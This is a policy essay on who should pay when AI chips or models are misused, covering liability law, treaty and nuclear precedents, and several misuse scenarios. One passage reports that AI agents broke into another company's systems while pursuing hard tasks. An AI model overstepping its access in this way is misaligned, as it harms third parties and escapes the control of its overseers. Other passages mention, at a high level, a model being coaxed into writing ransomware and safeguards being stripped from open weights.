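Suppliers can foresee misuse, and since the Super Micro indictment, chipmakers can't claim to be surprised by diversion. But almost any general-purpose product will help someone do harm, and nobody expects truck makers to guarantee that criminals won't use their trucks. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued social media companies for letting the group use their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, largely because the companies had offered the group the same services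 as everyone else. A guarantee for AI products would therefore need to cover a narrow risk, such as the diversion of data center chips to a restricted country.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For a hosted model, that is usually the developer, who can inspect requests and refuse them. A chipmaker can see little of how its chips are used after the sale, while a cloud operator knows more about its customers and can end their access within minutes.

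However, suppliers sometimes know little about misuse because they don't look for it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang told lawmakers he had been unaware that chips were being diverted through Megaspeed, and that Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness". If liability depends on what a supplier knew, ignorance can save it money, whereas a guarantee would make it liable regardless of what it knew.

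The victims' lack of consent matters because contracts can protect only the people who sign them. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes one AI provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Those terms may determine whether the provider or the customer pays, but they don't bind a stranger whose computers the customer's agent damages.

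Suppliers can reply that they did not choose the attack either. An army or a criminal did, and courts often hold that a seller isn't legally responsible for injuries caused by someone else's deliberate crime. In June 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously threw out Mexico's suit accusing American gun companies of knowingly supplying dealers who sold to traffickers. The Court relied on a 2005 law that protects the gun industry from most suits over crimes committed with its products, and found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies aided illegal sales. No similar law protects chipmakers or model developers. The wrongdoer should pay first, but hackers are often anonymous, and foreign armies have immunity. That is a good reason for someone else to compensate the victims, but it doesn't settle whether suppliers or taxpayers should do so.

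Whether a guarantee makes a supplier more careful depends on how much it expects to pay. A precaution is worth buying if

C < q × d × H

where C is its cost, d is how much it lowers the chance of harm, H is the size of the harm, and q is the share of that harm the supplier would really have to pay for. Suppose monitoring costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion harm from 3 percent to 1 percent. If the supplier pays for everything, monitoring saves it $20 million a year on average. If victims can prove their case only 40 percent of the time, the saving falls to $8 million and the supplier does without. The result is the same if victims always win but the supplier has only $400 million, because the rest of the judgment is worthless.

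The Future of Life Institute (2026) similarly argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about design, training and safety decisions is inside a few companies. It compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which are risky even with safeguards. Strict liability, which does not require the victim to prove fault, would raise q. But strict liability would not help if the company could not pay, so a guarantee against very large harms also needs compulsory insurance or a common fund.

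A guarantee can also make people less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A data center operator that expects Nvidia to pay for missing chips has less reason to guard them, and Nvidia has less reason to check on the operator if it is insured itself. Insurers limit this by making customers pay part of each loss and raising premiums after a claim. Nvidia could likewise make the operator reimburse part of any payment under the guarantee.

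Competition from suppliers that offer no guarantee is harder to deal with. A guarantee would raise the price of American products, most of all for the riskiest buyers, who would therefore be the first to switch. This is already a serious danger for models, because buyers can download good Chinese ones for free, but not yet for the best chips, because Huawei cannot make enough to replace Nvidia's.

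American policymakers disagree about whether to use the threat of liability. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes nearly the opposite of a guarantee. Developers who opt in to certification by private bodies, overseen by the government, would be protected from tort suits (civil claims for injury) over customers' misuse. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) notes that immunity should in principle encourage companies to be open about their practices. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September 2026 that safety is best assured if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) likewise sees liability for severe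 harms as the backstop that would make developers take their other obligations seriously. Ball's proposal would replace a duty based on outcomes with a pledge to follow good practices. This makes sense where certifiers know which practices work, but they are still learning which ones work for frontier models.

### What states have promised one another

Governments have rarely guaranteed against misuse of their exports. The closest precedents mostly concern states that gave up nuclear weapons or whose neighbors bought arms.

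In June 1968, shortly before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 255. The council recognized that it, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear state with nuclear weapons. It also welcomed statements by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union that they intended to help any non-nuclear treaty member attacked or threatened in this way. In Resolution 984, adopted in April 1995, the council took note of statements by all five recognized nuclear powers, which included promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear treaty members. Four of the five attached exceptions. The council also said it intended to recommend procedures for compensating a victim at the aggressor's expense.

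These assurances were not very credible because a permanent member that carried out an attack could veto the council's response, and the states promising help could decide what help to give. India had wanted firmer protection after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It abstained on Resolution 255, stayed out of the treaty and tested its own nuclear device in 1974. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so the promises of help remain untested.

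The Budapest Memorandum has been tested. Ukraine signed it with the United States, Britain and Russia on December 5, 1994, as part of a deal to give up about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads that the Soviet Union had left on its territory. The other three promised to respect Ukraine's borders, refrain from force and economic coercion, and seek help from the Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of nuclear aggression. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a military commitment like the one NATO members have.

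Ukraine sent the last nuclear warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The Budapest Memorandum required the parties to consult if questions arose, but Russia refused when Ukraine asked for consultations in 2014. The United States and Britain eventually sent large amounts of aid, though the memorandum did not oblige them to.

The immediate parts of the bargain held up better than the longer-term promises. Russia supplied reactor fuel in return for the uranium in the warheads, and Washington helped pay for dismantling missiles. The longer-term promises had no court, penalty or duty of defense behind them, and Russia, the signatory most able to harm Ukraine, was one of those promising not to. A government that accepts limits on its AI industry in return for security promises would be wise to ask for something concrete, such as money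 in escrow.

American law contains a more durable commitment to Israel. Since 2008, the executive branch has had to determine, when notifying Congress of a major arms sale to another Middle Eastern country, that the sale will not harm Israel's "qualitative military edge". The statute defines this edge as the ability to defeat any credible conventional threat with minimal damage and casualties. In 2020, when the United States wanted to sell F-35 fighters to the United Arab Emirates, it promised to strengthen Israel's forces too, and Israel dropped its objection. The sale later stalled, partly over the UAE's use of Huawei equipment.

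The US commitment to preserve Israel's military edge when selling arms to its neighbors is relatively credible because it takes effect before the sale, when the United States can still refuse. Israel can judge whether its edge is slipping, and its supporters in Congress will complain if it is. The United States can also compensate Israel with more weapons. But the executive branch assesses its own compliance, and the law does not guarantee how a neighbor will use a particular plane. Congress could adopt a similar rule for AI chips, for example by requiring a finding that large sales to China would not weaken Taiwan's defenses. Officials would struggle to make that finding honestly because, unlike counting fighter planes, it would require guessing what an army might do with a data center.

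Space law offers a rare example of states guaranteeing compensation. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite is liable for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, regardless of fault, even if a private company owns it. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, about half of what Canada had claimed. States could accept this duty because satellites rarely fall on anyone and investigators can usually identify the owner, whereas AI misuse is more common and harder to trace.

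### What companies already owe

**Product liability.** A manufacturer generally has to pay for injuries that a defective product causes, even if it was careful. The defect may be a manufacturing fault, an unsafe design or a missing warning. An H100 chip that works perfectly for a hostile army has none of these defects. A model whose safeguards fail too easily might have an unsafe design, but courts have had trouble applying rules written for physical goods to software.

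The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle part of this question by treating AI systems as products. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could sue developers. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* says a plaintiff alleging defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible. The bill therefore falls short of a guarantee, because a developer with the best available design might owe nothing for defective design.

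Foreign victims may struggle to sue in American courts. After the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands, an American judge sent the victims' lawsuits to India. The company settled there for $470 million in 1989. A guarantee attached to exports would have to specify that people injured abroad can claim and where they can do so.

In most countries with nuclear power, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for an accident even if it did nothing wrong. The law often limits the amount and requires insurance. In the United States, the operator of a large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Because they share the bill, each owner has a reason to care about the others' safety. A few frontier AI developers could adopt a similar pool.

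Nuclear law usually protects reactor suppliers by directing all claims to the operator. India departed from this model in 2010 by letting operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. In the following years, American companies sold India no reactors, while Russia kept building them there. Westinghouse's bankruptcy and high costs also contributed to the lack of American sales. India dropped the provision in December 2025. The episode supports the worry that buyers who demand guarantees will end up with state-backed suppliers.

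When the damage from a catastrophe exceeds a company's financial cover, the state can end up funding the company's guarantee without anyone having planned it. Tepco, the owner of the Fukushima plant, had unlimited liability for the 2011 accident but was required to have only ¥120 billion in financial cover. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, and the Japanese government had to advance most of the money.

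The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis 2026), a model bill for American states, would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, as for other ultra-hazardous activities. The bill's findings describe harms too large for any victim or business customer to absorb or insure. Some would also be too large for the developer, so the nuclear industry's rules on insurance and shared payment matter as much as the rule on fault. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw a different lesson from nuclear energy and other industries. They propose detailed safety documentation because secrecy inside AI companies makes liability hard to establish.

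Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, 2026. Jacobs had said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that under the bill, Americans' safety would never depend on "a company's promise". According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft's liability clause would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

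The clause seems to fit an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems while working on an innocent task. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and attributed this to models using "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The clause fits misuse less well. If a criminal asks a model for a hacking program and gets one, the user intended the result, even though the developer did not. The developer's liability would depend on whose intention counts. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

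Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that another draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm done by their agents. None of these bills has become law.

### Chips for Peace

Most of these precedents deal with harm after it happens. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain among states that would try to prevent it. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI, and cooperate to keep nonmembers from acquiring high-risk systems. The name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he offered other countries help with civilian nuclear energy.

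Each commitment supports the others. Benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and export controls on chips and cloud computing stop outsiders from ignoring the rules and pulling ahead. Poorer members could choose among subsidized access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power for running them, training for local experts, and cash. An intergovernmental body would write safety standards, but each state would put them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance, and a state that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to frontier chips and models.

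The proposal falls short of a full guarantee because it does not require members to compensate people harmed by their exports. But it asks suppliers to accept duties along with buyers, which most American chip agreements have not done. It also gives buyers something to lose every year. O'Keefe warns, however, that a state might leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received. Reserved computing time in another member's data center would end when membership did, so it would give a recipient more reason to keep to the agreement than a shipment of chips would, though the recipient may value it less because it can be lost.

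O'Keefe acknowledges that AI chips have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium, that nobody knows whether states can verify compliance at an acceptable cost, and that governments may be lenient toward their own companies and military projects. The threat of exclusion has also weakened since 2024, because a state outside the agreement can download open-weight models only months behind the best. The threat still matters to a state that wants to train its own frontier models.

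### Chips resold to a hostile army

Suppose an Indonesian cloud company buys 1,000 H100s, promises to keep them in Jakarta and secretly resells them to a hostile army. The army uses them to sort drone footage and choose targets, and one of its strikes kills 20 people. If Nvidia had guaranteed against misuse, the victims' families would have to show that these chips contributed to that strike, even though the army might have found the same target without them. Insurance policies usually exclude acts of war, so Nvidia would probably have to pay any compensation itself.

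Victims have begun to bring similar claims over ordinary chips. In December 2025, Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in Texas, alleging that the companies had failed to keep their parts out of Russian and Iranian weapons. A data center chip that helped choose a target would be harder for lawyers to identify than a part recovered from a missile's wreckage, because it leaves no trace at the site.

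A payment for each diverted chip would avoid most questions about cause. At $35,000 each, roughly the price of one chip's share of a server, the 1,000 chips would cost Nvidia $35 million whether or not anyone died. Applied to all the diverted chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025, the rule would have produced a bill of $9.8 billion, enough to fund many site visits. But a supplier that owes money only when someone finds a diverted chip has a reason not to look. The payment should also be due when nobody can account for a chip, with allowances for ordinary breakdowns.

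The money would not protect a country from further attacks. Washington could promise to sanction the army's suppliers or send air defenses, but it has avoided such commitments even to close partners, and a smuggled shipment of chips is unlikely to change that.

### A model coaxed into writing an attack tool

Suppose a criminal tricks a hosted model into writing a program that locks a hospital's records, and the hospital loses $50 million. The case for a guarantee is stronger here than for chips, because the developer could have seen the request and refused it.

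The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, takes a more limited approach. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to implement reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A developer whose filter stops 99 percent of hacking requests would have a good defense under the bill, whereas a guarantee would require it to pay for an attack that got through.

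The developer might fairly object that a free model would have written the same program. A guarantee could excuse a developer that can prove this, since the developer has the records of what the user asked and what the model answered. The burden of proof should stay on developers even if the records are gone, so that they can't escape the guarantee by deleting them. The hospital would still have to find out which model the attacker used, and may never do so unless the police catch him.

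With those limits, a capped guarantee backed by insurance seems reasonable for hosted models with proven hacking abilities. Developers could learn something about the quality of their safeguards from the premiums, though insurers have little past data for setting prices. The cap should be high enough to cause a serious financial loss, because a developer that can pay a small fixed price per attack may treat it as an ordinary business cost.

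### Published weights altered by strangers

After a developer publishes a model's weights, someone else can remove the safeguards and use the model to plan an attack. The developer cannot see or undo the change, so it could not fulfil a duty to prevent misuse after publication.

Two proposals would place liability on those who modify an AI product. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would treat businesses that substantially modify or deliberately misuse an AI product as developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The AI LEAD Act would make deployers, the people who put a system to use, liable when they make substantial changes that the developer has not authorized. That condition works badly for open-weight models, because their licenses usually authorize changes in advance.

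Someone who alters and misuses a model may be anonymous or have no money, so rules that hold only that person liable often leave the victim without compensation. Making the developer pay for harm caused by any altered copy would solve that, but it would expose the developer to unlimited claims over thousands of versions it had never seen. Careful American developers would probably stop publishing capable models, while developers beyond the reach of American courts would continue.

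It is fairer to hold developers responsible for the decision to publish. They can first test the model without its safeguards. If the stripped model gives attackers substantial help that they could not get elsewhere, a developer that publishes the model anyway should be liable for the resulting harm, even if a stranger has altered the file. If a competent test finds no such danger, the developer should not be liable for what strangers do later.
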